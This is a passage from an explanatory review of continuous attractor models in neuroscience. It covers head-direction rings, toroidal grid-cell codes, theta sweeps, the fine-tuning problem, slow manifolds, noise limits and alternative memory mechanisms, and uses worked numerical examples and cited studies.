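A Hebbian rule, the kind that stores patterns in a Hopfield network, can in principle produce the ring's weights. Suppose that a landmark or another outside cue drives the cells while the animal looks around, so that at heading ψ the activity of cell j, measured from its average, is cos(θ_j − ψ). A connection that changes in proportion to the product of its two cells' activity will, after the animal has faced every direction equally often, have a strength proportional to

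average over ψ of cos(θ_j − ψ) cos(θ_k − ψ) = ½ cos(θ_j − θ_k)

This is the J1 term. An animal that mostly faces one way would get uneven weights that favour one heading. The rule also does not set the overall strength, so a small ring would need another process to adjust it. Noorman and colleagues mention synaptic scaling, in which a neuron strengthens or weakens its synapses together.

Insects probably inherit most of the layout. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) traced the counterparts of the fly's compass neurons in six other insect species and found their overall shape nearly identical in all of them. Khona and Fiete argue that a circuit that is conserved by evolution and needs little experience should have an orderly layout, because growing neurons can then find their partners by position. They therefore predict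 that the circuit where the mammalian heading signal originates is also orderly. If the ring instead develops through learning, its cells could lie in any order, and the pattern might not be visible in the weights of one area, because part of it could be in the connections that read out the heading.

Real wiring is far less regular than a cosine. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) tested whether such wiring could still hold a heading. The researchers built networks from four maps of the fly's compass wiring and trained only the gains, one for each neuron or one for each cell type. Forty time steps after a cue, the networks' error was 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Each update multiplied a displacement along the ring by between 0.991 and 1.044, with medians close to 1, so displacements neither faded nor grew much. In pilot networks with partly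 or fully shuffled wiring, the multipliers ranged from 0.900 to 0.997. Over 40 updates, a multiplier of 0.998 preserves 92 per cent of a displacement, and one of 0.9 preserves less than 2 per cent.

Irregular wiring can therefore support a nearly continuous ring, and the fly's own wiring does so better than a shuffled version. But the gains had to be trained, and differences between reconstructions of the wiring were enough to break the trained networks. Those differences were about as large as the differences between individual flies, so a living fly would have to keep its gains in tune by some process that no wiring diagram shows. In the pilot, persistent homology also failed to classify the activity of the networks with real wiring as a ring, although the networks held their headings and their states formed a visibly round loop.

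## Toroidal attractors for position in space

Unlike heading, which is a single angle, position on the ground takes two coordinates and does not loop back on itself. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex beside the hippocampus, represent position with a repeating code. Each cell fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in phase, or how far each is shifted. One module's activity therefore specifies where the animal is within a repeating tile, but not which tile it is in.

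*Hexagons all the way down* describes an idealised grid cell as the sum of three plane waves:

r(x) = cos(k₁·(x − p)) + cos(k₂·(x − p)) + cos(k₃·(x − p))

Here x is the animal's position and p is the cell's phase. The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have equal lengths and point 120 degrees apart, so they sum to zero. Position affects firing only through the three angles k₁·x, k₂·x and k₃·x. These also sum to zero, so any two determine the third. Two angles that each wrap around specify a point on a torus.

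### How a sheet of neurons produces a grid

In attractor models, activity first forms a lattice across the neurons. The animal's movement then shifts this pattern, so each neuron fires at a lattice of places on the floor. In *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, Burak and Fiete (2009) simulated a sheet of neurons that all receive the same excitation. Each neuron inhibits a ring of others around it, and if the inhibition is strong enough, uniform activity breaks up into evenly spaced blobs.

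The ripple argument from the ring attractor shows why. Suppose each neuron inhibits only those at distance ℓ, with total strength w. Averaging a ripple of wavelength λ round a circle of radius ℓ multiplies it by J₀(2πℓ/λ), where J₀ is a Bessel function, a wave that shrinks as it goes on. For threshold-linear units, the height ε of the ripple then follows

τ dε/dt = [−wJ₀(2πℓ/λ) − 1]ε

J₀ is lowest, at −0.40, when λ = 1.64ℓ, so ripples of that wavelength grow first, once w exceeds about 2.5. Their peaks mostly inhibit their troughs, which reduces the competition the peaks face.

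Ripples in every direction grow equally at first. The threshold then favours sets of three ripples 120 degrees apart, because multiplying any two produces the third. These three add up to a triangular lattice of blobs about 1.9ℓ apart.

As on the ring, the weights follow the same pattern everywhere, so every shifted version of the lattice is also a steady state. Shifting it by one spacing along either of two lattice axes restores the original pattern. The distinct states therefore fill a single rhombus, and joining its opposite edges makes a torus.

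Velocity moves the lattice by the same shift mechanism as in the ring attractor, but with neurons for many directions instead of two. As the rat walks, one blob after another passes over each neuron. If the lattice moves one spacing for every 48 centimetres walked along an axis, each neuron fires every 48 centimetres. Halving the gain (how far the lattice moves per centimetre walked) would double that distance, so modules could in principle differ only in gain.

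Burak and Fiete drove a noiseless network of about 16,000 neurons with a rat's recorded velocity. After 20 minutes and 260 metres, its position error was below 15 centimetres, small enough to leave a sharp grid. They estimate that networks of plausible size with variable spiking could integrate velocity for 1 to 10 minutes and 10 to 100 metres.

That network joined neurons on opposite edges of the sheet, which the brain may not do. If the edges are free, blobs have to appear and vanish there without disturbing the rest. In the simulation, this worked when the excitation faded gradually towards the edges. With a somewhat sharper fade, the whole lattice rotated, and no neuron fired in a grid pattern. Khona and Fiete show that entorhinal cells with the same phase lie in a rough triangular lattice in the tissue, which gives some anatomical support for a sheet with many blobs.

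### Cell pairs when the grid changes

If connections within a module produce the grid, they also determine which cells fire together, even when the grid's spacing or orientation changes. Khona and Fiete review recordings in which new environments changed the spacing and orientation of grids while the relative phases of the cells stayed the same. A grid cell's firing on a straight track looks irregular but matches a straight slice through a two-dimensional lattice. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* reports that correlations between pairs of grid cells in one environment predicted those in another, with r = 0.55 for 15 cells in a rat and r = 0.95 for 13 cells in a mouse.

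Cells with overlapping maps will fire together in any model, so a better test is whether they still do when the maps disappear. Darkness disrupts the grid pattern in mice. *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing* measured how much more often two cells fired within half a second of each other than 1 to 1.5 seconds apart. This ratio was correlated between light and dark (r = 0.73), even though firing in the dark no longer had a stable relation to the room.

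### The torus in large recordings

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 cells in three rats to see the shape of a whole module's activity. They identified six modules. Most of the analysis used 65 to 165 cells per module, leaving out grid cells that were also tuned to head direction. The rats foraged in a square box, ran on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept.

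Gardner and colleagues used persistent homology, the method that revealed the ring in head-direction cells, and found a torus in the activity of all six modules as the rats foraged in the box. As a control, they shifted each cell's spike times at random, which keeps the cell's own firing pattern but breaks its timing relative to other cells. In 1,000 such shuffles, no loop or hollow persisted as long as those in the real data.

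The wagon-wheel track distorted the grids of individual cells, but the torus remained. Each cell also kept a similar preferred position on the torus, which moved by 31.5 degrees on average between the box and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees when the analysis shuffled the cells' identities. In most modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's actual position did.

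Five of the six modules still formed a torus in REM sleep, and four did in slow-wave sleep. The module that failed in both had only 72 cells, which may be too few to reveal a torus. The module that failed only in slow-wave sleep seems to have done so because it mixed cell types, since the torus reappeared when Gardner and colleagues analysed only its 69 cells that fired in bursts.

A network's activity can take its shape from a low-dimensional input, as O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella showed for rings. That explanation is harder to apply to grid cells, because the floor of a box is not a torus. The input would already have to repeat in space, and that repetition would itself need explaining. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found a torus even when head-fixed mice ran on a wheel and could move in only one dimension. Changing the gain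 or contrast of their virtual track shifted the torus relative to the track but preserved its shape.

The topological result depends on more than the positions of the cells' firing fields. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) conclude from recordings and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus visible. Moving spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus. Failing to find a torus is weak evidence against an attractor, because the timing of the activity and the choice of cells affect the result.

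The larger gap is that no one pushed the activity along the torus during these recordings, as Kim and colleagues did with the fly's ring. The invariance is strong evidence that the brain contains a toroidal attractor, but the circuit that generates it could extend beyond the entorhinal cells.

### Do place cells generate the grid?

In one family of models, each grid cell learns to sum the output of a set of place cells, and this learning produces its lattice. Two grid cells then fire together because they receive input from overlapping sets of place cells. But correlations between place cells do not persist across a change of environment or a night's sleep, whereas those between grid cells do. If grid cells only summed place-cell activity, the correlations between them should change too. Khona and Fiete conclude that the data rule these models out.

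The main evidence against attractor models of grid cells is that inactivating the hippocampus abolishes the grid. Almog, Tocker and colleagues (2019), in *During hippocampal inactivation, grid cells maintain synchrony*, reanalysed such an experiment, using 107 pairs of cells whose grids had disappeared. The pairs' temporal correlations before the inactivation correlated with those during it at r = 0.58, compared with −0.03 for pairs of cells from different sessions. The place cells had almost stopped firing, so they were probably not the source of the remaining coordination. Attractor models can explain the lost grid if the hippocampus supplies excitation or keeps the grid aligned with the room.

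This rescue is only partial, because the share of cell pairs with significant correlations fell from 57 to 26 per cent. Some grid cells also became head-direction cells with similar preferred directions, which would make them fire together anyway. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that a feedforward process outside the hippocampus, or a loop between the two regions, could still generate the grid.

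Modellers have also tried to combine the two accounts. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, attractors with different geometries produced grids of similar regularity and spacing, so how the cells connect cannot be inferred from a regular grid. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, grid and place cells emerge together, though the model produces only one module. Gardner and colleagues do not rule out feedforward mechanisms that work alongside an attractor. The invariance is evidence against place cells being the sole source of the grid, but it still allows them a large role in anchoring the grid and perhaps in learning it.

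### What several modules can represent together

A single module cannot distinguish places one grid spacing apart, but modules with different spacings can do so jointly. Take a straight track and three modules that can each resolve steps of 10 centimetres. An animal 370 centimetres from the start produces these phases:

| Spacing | Phase at 370 cm | Where else this phase occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
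| 30 cm | 10 cm | 10, 40, 70 cm and so on |
| 40 cm | 10 cm | 10, 50, 90 cm and so on |
| 50 cm | 20 cm | 20, 70, 120 cm and so on |

Suppose three grid-cell modules encode position along a line, with spacings of 30, 40 and 50 centimetres and phases 10 centimetres apart. At 370 centimetres, their phases are 10, 10 and 20 centimetres, a combination that doesn't recur until 970 centimetres. Together, the modules have 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 phases and can distinguish 60 positions over 6 metres. A fourth module with a spacing of 70 centimetres adds seven phases and extends the range to 42 metres. In general, the range can grow exponentially with the number of modules.

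This code's weakness is that a small error in one module can cause a large error in the decoded position. If the 30-centimetre module slips by 10 centimetres, to a phase of 20, the combination matches 170 centimetres, which is 2 metres from the original position. Only 10 of the 60 combinations correspond to places in a familiar enclosure 1 metre long, so most such errors would be detectable there. Khona and Fiete describe models that connect the modules through a shared network, which turns valid combinations into attractors and corrects invalid ones.

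Fixed modules are also quick to reuse. A map built as a look-up table has to learn an internal state for every location, whereas an integrator needs only to link one location to one state and connect the animal's velocity to the shift mechanism. It can then assign states to places the animal has never visited, and each place gets the same state whichever route the animal takes. Connecting a different velocity signal would let the same modules represent something other than space, such as a sound whose pitch rises and falls. In theory, several two-dimensional modules could together represent a variable with more than two dimensions, up to six for three modules, but with lower resolution.

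Reuse could also help memory. In a Hopfield network, storing new patterns can destroy the old ones. If the stable states already exist, learning only has to associate each memory with one of them. Models built this way lose old memories gradually as new ones accumulate. These states cannot take an arbitrary form, so the content of a memory has to be stored in its associations. For Khona and Fiete, how the brain might use such states for memory is a crucial open question.

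### Distorted and re-anchored grids

Real grids are less regular than those in the models. When experimenters stretch or compress a familiar box, the grid often stretches or compresses with it. An attractor account limits the possible causes of this change, though it does not predict its size. If the torus stays the same, the distortion must come from how the animal's movement and surroundings map onto the torus. For example, a lower velocity gain in one direction would stretch the grid in that direction. Or a wall might shift the phase each time the animal reaches it. Averaging over paths that began at different walls would then produce a map that looks stretched, even though the lattice never changed.

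*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence code of 2-D trajectories* offers a rival explanation, in which grid cells encode paths as sequences of activity. If the start and end of a sequence depend on boundaries, moving the boundaries rescales the grid. The theory explains this stretching more directly than a torus does, but it still has to account for the fixed relations between cells in sleep.

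*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (Peng, Throm and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Mice left a home base, searched an arena for a lever that often changed place, and pressed it to release food at home. Some trials took place in complete darkness, so the mice had to find their way back mainly from their own movements. The 931 grid cells had clear grids during ordinary foraging but not during this task, whether the light was on or off.

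The cells still tracked position. On the way out in the dark, many fired at particular positions in the arena, whereas on the way home their firing depended mostly on distance from the lever. The lattice had apparently shifted to a new anchor at the lever, so averaging all the trials in room coordinates blurred it out. Relations between cells' firing were largely preserved, with a correlation of 0.89 between foraging and dark trials across 1,863 pairs of cells. The direction of movement that the cells represented drifted, and the drift predicted which way a mouse would head for home. The attractor account predicts the stable relations and allows the drift, but explaining why the lattice shifts at the lever requires a separate theory of anchoring.

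### Sweeps ahead of the animal

The represented position also moves away from the animal on a faster timescale. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* decoded position in steps of 10 milliseconds from recordings in 16 rats. Within a theta cycle, which lasts about 125 milliseconds, the decoded position often started at the rat and swept out in a straight line, about 24 degrees to one side of the head direction. In the next cycle, it usually swept to the other side. The average sweep was 22 centimetres long, which requires a speed of about 1.8 metres per second to cover in one cycle. The rat whose path Burak and Fiete used never exceeded 1 metre per second, so the shift mechanism must receive more than the animal's own velocity.

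Several features of sweeps fit a torus well. Sweeps extend beyond the walls of the box and the edges of elevated tracks, to places the rat has never visited. This fits a lattice that the network generates internally, since such a lattice need not end at a wall. In 31 modules, sweep length was almost proportional to grid spacing (r = 0.95) and averaged about a fifth of it, so sweeps cover roughly the same distance on every module's torus.

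Spike timing also suggests that the wiring required by the shift mechanism exists. Cells that carry an alternating direction signal appear to excite grid cells tuned to the same direction. These grid cells appear to excite ordinary grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction by an average of 26 per cent of the lattice spacing. The match between predicted and measured directions is noisy, with a standard deviation of 55 degrees, and spike timing is only indirect evidence of a synapse.

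The basic attractor model does not predict the sweeps, because nothing in it makes a stationary bump leave the animal's position and come back eight times a second. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (Ji, Chu and colleagues, 2025) adds adaptation, the tendency of a neuron's firing to fall while its input stays constant.

A simplified version shows how adaptation makes a bump move. Suppose each unit builds up a trace of its recent activity with time constant τ_a, and the network subtracts m times that trace from the unit's input. If the bump is a small distance s ahead of the trace, it moves away at speed ms/τ, while the trace follows at speed s/τ_a. The distance between them changes according to

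ds/dt = (m/τ − 1/τ_a)s

If m is greater than τ/τ_a, the bump moves away from its own trace. With τ = 10 milliseconds and τ_a = 100 milliseconds, subtracting just over a tenth of the trace is enough. Input about the animal's actual position then pulls the bump back.

In the full model, the sweeps start in a ring attractor for direction. The activity bump swings to one side of the head's direction, the cells it activated adapt, and the bump then swings to the other side. A theta-frequency input sets the pace. The ring's output pushes the bump on the grid cells' torus in the same direction, and adaptation there carries it further. With suitable parameters, the model produces sweeps about 25 degrees to each side. Without adaptation, both bumps follow the animal.

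In earlier recordings from the thalamus, Ji and colleagues found that head-direction cells that fired mainly on alternate theta cycles had broader tuning than others, as expected if a bump swings over them from both sides. Sweeps should also be longer relative to the grid spacing towards the lower end of the entorhinal cortex, where adaptation is stronger. That ratio was close to constant in the 16 rats, but the prediction is still open. The alternation could also come from two subcircuits taking turns, as they do in the spinal circuits for walking, rather than from adaptation.

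Setting a sweep's direction may require a further input. The alternation of hippocampal sweeps between the arms of a T-shaped maze is, on its own, poor evidence of planning. Earlier researchers who saw this alternation suggested that the animal was considering its options. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* simulated entorhinal sweeps that ignored the shape of the maze, and a decoder limited to the maze's arms still placed the resulting hippocampal sweeps alternately in the left and right arms.

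Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, tested five rats in a maze of platforms that often forced them to face away or move away from a remembered goal. The sweeps pointed towards the goal more consistently than in the direction the rats were moving or facing, and did so more strongly before correct choices. To reproduce this, they had to add a goal-direction input to the adaptation model. They recorded only place cells, so it remains unknown whether sweeps on the grid cells' torus also turn towards a goal.

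## Why exact continuous attractors break, and what takes their place

A discrete attractor tolerates small errors in its weights. If the self-connection of the single-unit memory weakens from 2 to 1.9, its stable states move only from ±0.96 to ±0.95. A continuous attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero at every point along it, and almost any change in the weights makes that eigenvalue slightly positive or negative. This sensitivity is called the fine-tuning problem. Synapses change during learning and fluctuate on their own, so a brain could not keep exact weights for long even if it found them. CATNIP Lab's blog post *Bringing back Continuous Attractors* concludes that continuous attractors that need fine-tuning "cannot exist in the wild".

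Yet eye position, heading and grid-cell activity behave much as if continuous attractors existed, probably because a slightly damaged attractor works almost as well as a perfect one for a limited time.

### Breaking a line attractor with two units

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, start from two units that inhibit each other, with W = [0, −1; −1, 0] and a constant input b = [1; 1]. With time in units of τ, the rates follow

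dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]⁺

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]⁺

While both brackets are positive, each right-hand side is zero when x₁ + x₂ = 1. The fixed points therefore fill the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The sum S and the difference D of the two rates follow

dS/dt = −2S + 2

dD/dt = 0

The eigenvalues are −2 and 0. A push off the line decays quickly, while D keeps its value, so D stores the memory.

Now add α to both self-connections and β to both cross-connections. The difference then follows

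dD/dt = (α − β)D

The memory survives only if α and β are exactly equal. With α = −0.2 and β = 0.1, D shrinks at a rate of 0.3, and every starting state ends at the single fixed point (0.48, 0.48). With α = 0.1 and β = −0.2, D grows at the same rate until one unit is silent and the other fires at a rate of 1.11, so the line attractor has become a two-choice decision circuit. Changing the constant inputs to 1.1 and 0.9 also destroys the memory, because D then rises at a steady 0.2, whatever its value, until the second unit falls silent.

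Ságodi and colleagues calculate that a small random change to all four weights leaves one stable fixed point with probability 3/4, and two stable points with an unstable one between them with probability 1/4. These probabilities depend on whether each end of the line is stable. The state in which only unit 1 is active is stable if unit 1's connection to itself has risen by more than its connection to unit 2, which happens half the time. The same holds for unit 2. Both ends are stable a quarter of the time, which gives the three fixed points. Half the time only one end is stable, and every memory drifts to it. In the remaining quarter neither end is stable, and every memory drifts to a point in between.

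### Breaking a ring

Ságodi and colleagues also perturbed the fly-compass model of Noorman and colleagues, using six neurons and J1 = 4, one of the exact strengths at which a ring this small can hold any heading. They added random numbers with a variance of 0.01 to the weights. The continuum collapsed to between 2 and 12 fixed points, depending on the perturbation. A ring with 12 fixed points has six stable headings, but a ring with 2 has only one, and every stored heading eventually drifts to it.

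The number of fixed points is always even because the ring is closed. If the flow around the ring is dθ/dt = f(θ), with f continuous, then f returns to its starting value after a full turn, so it must cross zero downwards as often as upwards. Each downward crossing is a stable fixed point, and each upward crossing is an unstable one. If f never crosses zero, the state circulates in a limit cycle. In the six-neuron ring, this happened only for exceptional perturbations. The number of fixed points depended on the perturbation's direction, meaning the pattern of changes across the weights, and did not change with its size over some range.

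Mo (2026) calls these two outcomes pinning and drift in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*. Pinning destroys information because it merges different headings. But if drift rotates every heading at the same steady speed, the headings stay distinct, and a downstream circuit with access to the speed and the delay could undo the error. A test that only measures whether nearby states converge or separate would miss this uniform drift.

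### The surface that survives

Even after it breaks, the two-unit network keeps much of its structure. With α = −0.2 and β = 0.1, activity first collapses onto the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.95, close to the old one, and then creeps along it. Smaller changes in the same proportions, α = −2ε and β = ε, give these time constants if τ is 100 milliseconds:

| ε | Return to the line | Decay along the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
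| 0.1 | 0.048 s | 0.33 s |
| 0.01 | 0.050 s | 3.3 s |
| 0.001 | 0.050 s | 33 s |
| 0 | 0.050 s | No decay |

Ságodi and colleagues argue that continuous attractors in general degrade in this way. They rely on the persistent manifold theorem, which goes back to the mathematician Neil Fenichel. Suppose a perturbation changes the dynamics to

dx/dt = f(x) + ε p(x)

where p has a maximum size of 1, so ε is the size of the perturbation. Near the attractor, one can describe the state by its position y along the attractor and its displacement z off it:

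dy/dt = ε g(y, z, ε)

dz/dt = h(y, z, ε)

At ε = 0, y does not change, as a continuous attractor requires. The theorem requires smooth dynamics and an attractor that is bounded, includes its edges, and is normally hyperbolic. Normally hyperbolic here means that displacements off the attractor shrink at no less than some fixed positive rate everywhere along it.

For a small enough ε, the perturbed system has a surface with the same topology as the old attractor, at a distance of order ε from it. The surface still attracts nearby states, and a state on it can leave only through an edge, which a ring or torus does not have. States move along this surface, called a slow manifold, at a speed of order ε, and its fixed points or limit cycles determine where the memory eventually ends up. The two-unit network has a kink at its threshold, so the theorem, which assumes smoothness, does not strictly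 cover it, but Ságodi and colleagues cite an extension for networks of this type.

"Small enough" depends on how strongly the surface attracts. Mo gives explicit bounds for a network that updates in steps. If each step, before any error, preserves displacements along the attractor and multiplies displacements off it by at most ρ, then an error of size a that acts directly along the attractor changes a stored difference by up to a fraction a per step. An error can also act indirectly, by turning some displacement along the attractor into displacement off it (size c) and some of that back again (size b). This indirect effect is only about bc/(1 − ρ), because the network shrinks the displacement in between.

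With ρ = 0.5, a direct error of 1 per cent per step can reduce a stored difference to 37 per cent of its size after 100 steps. An indirect error whose two parts, b and c, are both 1 per cent leaves about 98 per cent. In Mo's tests, a tenfold increase in a direct error sped up the damage about tenfold, while a tenfold increase in both parts of an indirect error sped it up about a hundredfold. The number of wrong weights therefore matters less than whether their errors push the state along the attractor.

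### How far a stored value can move

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If a slow manifold is bounded, attracting and normally hyperbolic, and the highest speed of the flow along it is η, then some perturbation no larger than η turns it into an exact continuous attractor. The perturbation subtracts the flow along the manifold, which leaves every point on it at rest. The speed η therefore measures how close a system is to an exact continuous attractor, regardless of which fixed points it has. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) uses this measure for trained networks in which pooled activity scales down each unit's response, and reports speeds of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴.

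The converse concerns the flow in state space, so a real circuit may not be able to make the correction by adjusting its synapses.

The same speed limits the memory error. Averaged over all starting points on the manifold,

average distance moved after time t ≤ tη

If a ring has six stable headings 60 degrees apart, unstable ones halfway between, and a top drift speed of 1 degree per second, the average error after 5 seconds is at most 5 degrees. After a minute, the bound set by speed is 60 degrees, which is uninformative because no heading can drift more than 30 degrees before it reaches a stable one. The error depends on speed over short times and on the number and spacing of the fixed points over long times. Two circuits can therefore perform equally well in a 5-second task and very differently in a 5-minute one. In the recurrent networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained, the speed bound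 held over the length of the training task.

### Noise along the attractor

Even with exact weights, a memory drifts over time, because a continuous attractor cannot correct noise that pushes activity along it. Khona and Fiete give the resulting variance as proportional to KT/N for K stored dimensions, T seconds and N neurons. It grows with time because successive random steps add up, and it falls with N because each neuron's noise has less influence in a larger network. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so holding a value four times as long doubles the error, and using four times as many neurons halves it.

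In simulations of grid cells, Burak and Fiete measured how fast noise moved the lattice of activity across the sheet of neurons. They found a diffusion constant of roughly 2,500/N neurons squared per second, where N is the number of neurons, which gives 0.25 for a network of 10,000. Taking the typical displacement after t seconds as √(0.25t), the lattice moves 1.6 neurons in 10 seconds and 10 neurons, about half its spacing, in 400 seconds. For a grid cell that fires every 48 centimetres, these displacements are errors of about 4 and 24 centimetres. After 400 seconds, the cell would be firing in the gaps between its usual fields. A network of 1,000 neurons would reach that point in 40 seconds.

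Burak and Fiete, in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, derive how such a memory degrades in general. If D is the diffusion constant, the variance after time T is 2DT, and

2D ≥ 1/(τ²J)

Here J is the rate at which the network's spikes provide information about the stored value. An ideal observer who watches the spikes for a short time Δt can estimate the value with a variance of 1/(JΔt). The inequality therefore means that the memory's variance is at least the variance of an estimate made from one time constant of spikes, multiplied by the number of time constants that have passed. Suppose τ is 100 milliseconds and the observer can estimate a heading to within 2 degrees from the spikes in that time. After 10 seconds, or 100 time constants, the memory's error is at least 2 × √100 = 20 degrees. Reducing this minimum to 5 degrees would take about 16 times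 as many neurons.

Noise can also cause a systematic drift. Burak and Fiete note that slight adjustments to the weights could cancel this drift. The random part of the movement would remain whatever the adjustment. This randomness can come from a network's own chaotic activity instead of from unreliable neurons. The network in *Continuous parameter working memory in a balanced chaotic neural network* (2015) had no added noise, but its chaotic activity made it fluctuate along an approximate line attractor with a time constant of about 9 seconds.

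The layout of the states also affects how far noise moves the stored value. If a ring has twice the radius in state space, the same push moves the stored angle half as far. Mo shows that when noise is equally strong in all directions and the overall size of the representation is fixed, local diffusion is lowest if equal changes in each stored coordinate cover equal distances in state space. This is a possible reason for the isometry that experimenters look for in integrators. When noise is stronger in some directions than in others, a different layout is better.

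When there is noise, a ring with a few shallow stable points can hold a heading better than a perfectly tuned ring, because each stable point pulls the heading back after small random pushes. But this ring rounds the heading to a stable point when it first settles, and it fails to follow slow turns.

### Keeping an attractor in tune

*Nonlinear Manifolds Underlie Robust Representations of Continuous Variables in Recurrent Networks* (Lai, 2025) still describes the robust construction of continuous attractors as a long-standing problem. The best-supported way to correct an imperfect attractor is to learn from error, as the goldfish did when they retuned their eye-position integrator. This works for gaze because the image slips across the retina as soon as the eye drifts, which provides an immediate error signal. But an animal that remembers where food was can discover its error only when it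 gets there, if at all.

Homeostasis needs no such signal. In synaptic scaling, each neuron adjusts the strength of its inputs to keep its average firing near a target. If one neuron in a ring has unusually strong inputs, the bump tends to settle near it, and that neuron then fires more than the others. Scaling its inputs down removes this bias. But this works only if the animal faces all directions about equally often. If it mostly faces north, the north-preferring neurons will fire more than average even in a perfect ring, and scaling will wrongly weaken their inputs. The evidence that homeostasis keeps continuous attractors tuned comes mainly from models.

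It is also unclear how much symmetry brain circuits have in the first place. Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Symmetries and continuous attractors in disordered neural circuits*, point out that the symmetry these models require appears to be missing from recordings in mammals. They investigate how neurons that look disordered individually could still produce orderly dynamics together. In software, a programmer can impose the symmetry. Mo built networks in which every allowed parameter setting is symmetric, and random changes within those settings left the stored dimension intact to about one part in 10¹⁶, but synapses that change independently of their neighbours lack this protection.

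Sensory input can keep correcting the stored value even though the attractor remains imperfect. Suppose noise makes the variance of a stored heading grow by 40 square degrees per second, as in the 20-degree example above, while a landmark shrinks small errors with a time constant of half a second. The variance then levels off at 10 square degrees, an error of about 3 degrees, and stays there while the landmark is in view. Consistent with this account, the errors of the fly's compass grow in the dark. Sensory input cannot correct the memory of a colour or a face that is no longer present.

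Other proposals add a stabilising ingredient to the circuit. In *Astrocytic resource diffusion stabilizes persistent activity in neural fields*, Palmer, Cihak and colleagues (2026) propose that astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons, play this role. Their argument is entirely mathematical and uses no recordings. *An oscillatory mechanism for multi-level storage in short-term memory* replaces the continuum with several separate firing levels, any of which a network can hold with the help of a rhythmic input. A simulated network of 1,000 neurons kept count of positive and negative pulses even with continuous noise about a third as large as the pulses. If the levels are close enough together, behaviour may not distinguish them from a continuum.

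### Other ways to hold a value

A circuit could also avoid continuous attractors by storing an angle as the phase of an oscillation. If the oscillation is an isolated limit cycle, it survives small changes in the weights, which alter only its shape and period. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) develop this idea in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*. When several oscillations have periods with no common multiple, the state moves around a torus without ever repeating exactly, and the attractor is quasi-periodic. Their paper describes a way to integrate and hold a heading with such oscillations that also produces a persistent bump of activity.

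Park and colleagues' main argument concerns learning. Learning from an error requires information about how a small earlier change would have affected the result. Near a stable fixed point, small differences die away and this information is lost, even though the network may still store which of two options was presented. On a limit cycle, a small shift in phase lasts. Park and colleagues conjecture that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors are the only ones that both preserve this learning signal and survive small changes in the weights. Starting artificial networks with such oscillations improved their learning on tasks that depend on timing. The proposal is still a hypothesis for brains.

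Oscillations still require some precision. Suppose the phase difference between two 8-hertz oscillators stores a heading. If the frequency of one changes by 0.1 per cent, the difference drifts by 2.9 degrees per second, so decoding the heading requires the new frequency. Noise also accumulates along a limit cycle, for the same reason as on a ring of fixed points. According to Khona and Fiete, the resulting timing error grows with the square root of elapsed time.

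Sequences of briefly active cells have better experimental support, including mouse recordings by Suzuki and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues. A chain without feedback does not need an eigenvalue of zero. It needs 100 stages of 100 milliseconds each to last 10 seconds. But if each stage passes on 99 per cent of a graded signal, only 37 per cent reaches the end, and at 101 per cent the signal grows 2.7-fold. A 1 per cent mistuning causes the same errors in a single integrating unit, so spreading a graded memory along a chain does not make tuning easier. All-or-nothing stages would be robust, but they could carry only a choice between separate options.

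A third possibility is that synapses store the memory. After a neuron fires, calcium left in its terminals can make its next spikes release more transmitter for a short time. A pattern of such changes could hold a memory while the cells are nearly silent, and a later burst of general input would bring the pattern back. In simulations, *Modulation of working memory duration by synaptic and astrocytic mechanisms* found that noise in the calcium, the supply of transmitter or the network's activity could make both silent and active memories temporary.

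During visual memory tasks, the early visual cortex carries weak traces of the remembered image. *Top-down feedback can explain the existence of working memory traces* (Rademaker, 2026) compares two network models of these traces, one with short-term synaptic plasticity and the other with feedback from areas further forward in the brain. Each model had to reproduce two experimental findings: people can select one item from several held in memory, and the traces survive distracting images. The feedback model reproduced both. The synaptic model had trouble with selection and failed on distraction, because it briefly stored whatever passed through the visual system, relevant or not.

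This is good evidence against synaptic traces as the main explanation for memory signals in the early visual cortex. It is weaker evidence about working memory as a whole, since synapses in the frontal areas might still store the items. Feedback does not explain how the sending area holds its signal, and that area may need its own attractor. If the two areas sustain the signal jointly, the strengths of the connections between them must again be tuned. If activity in each area decays with time constant τ and the areas excite each other with strengths g₁ and g₂, the slowest pattern has the eigenvalue (√(g₁g₂) − 1)/τ, which is zero only if g₁g₂ is exactly 1.

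### Can an approximate attractor be wrong?

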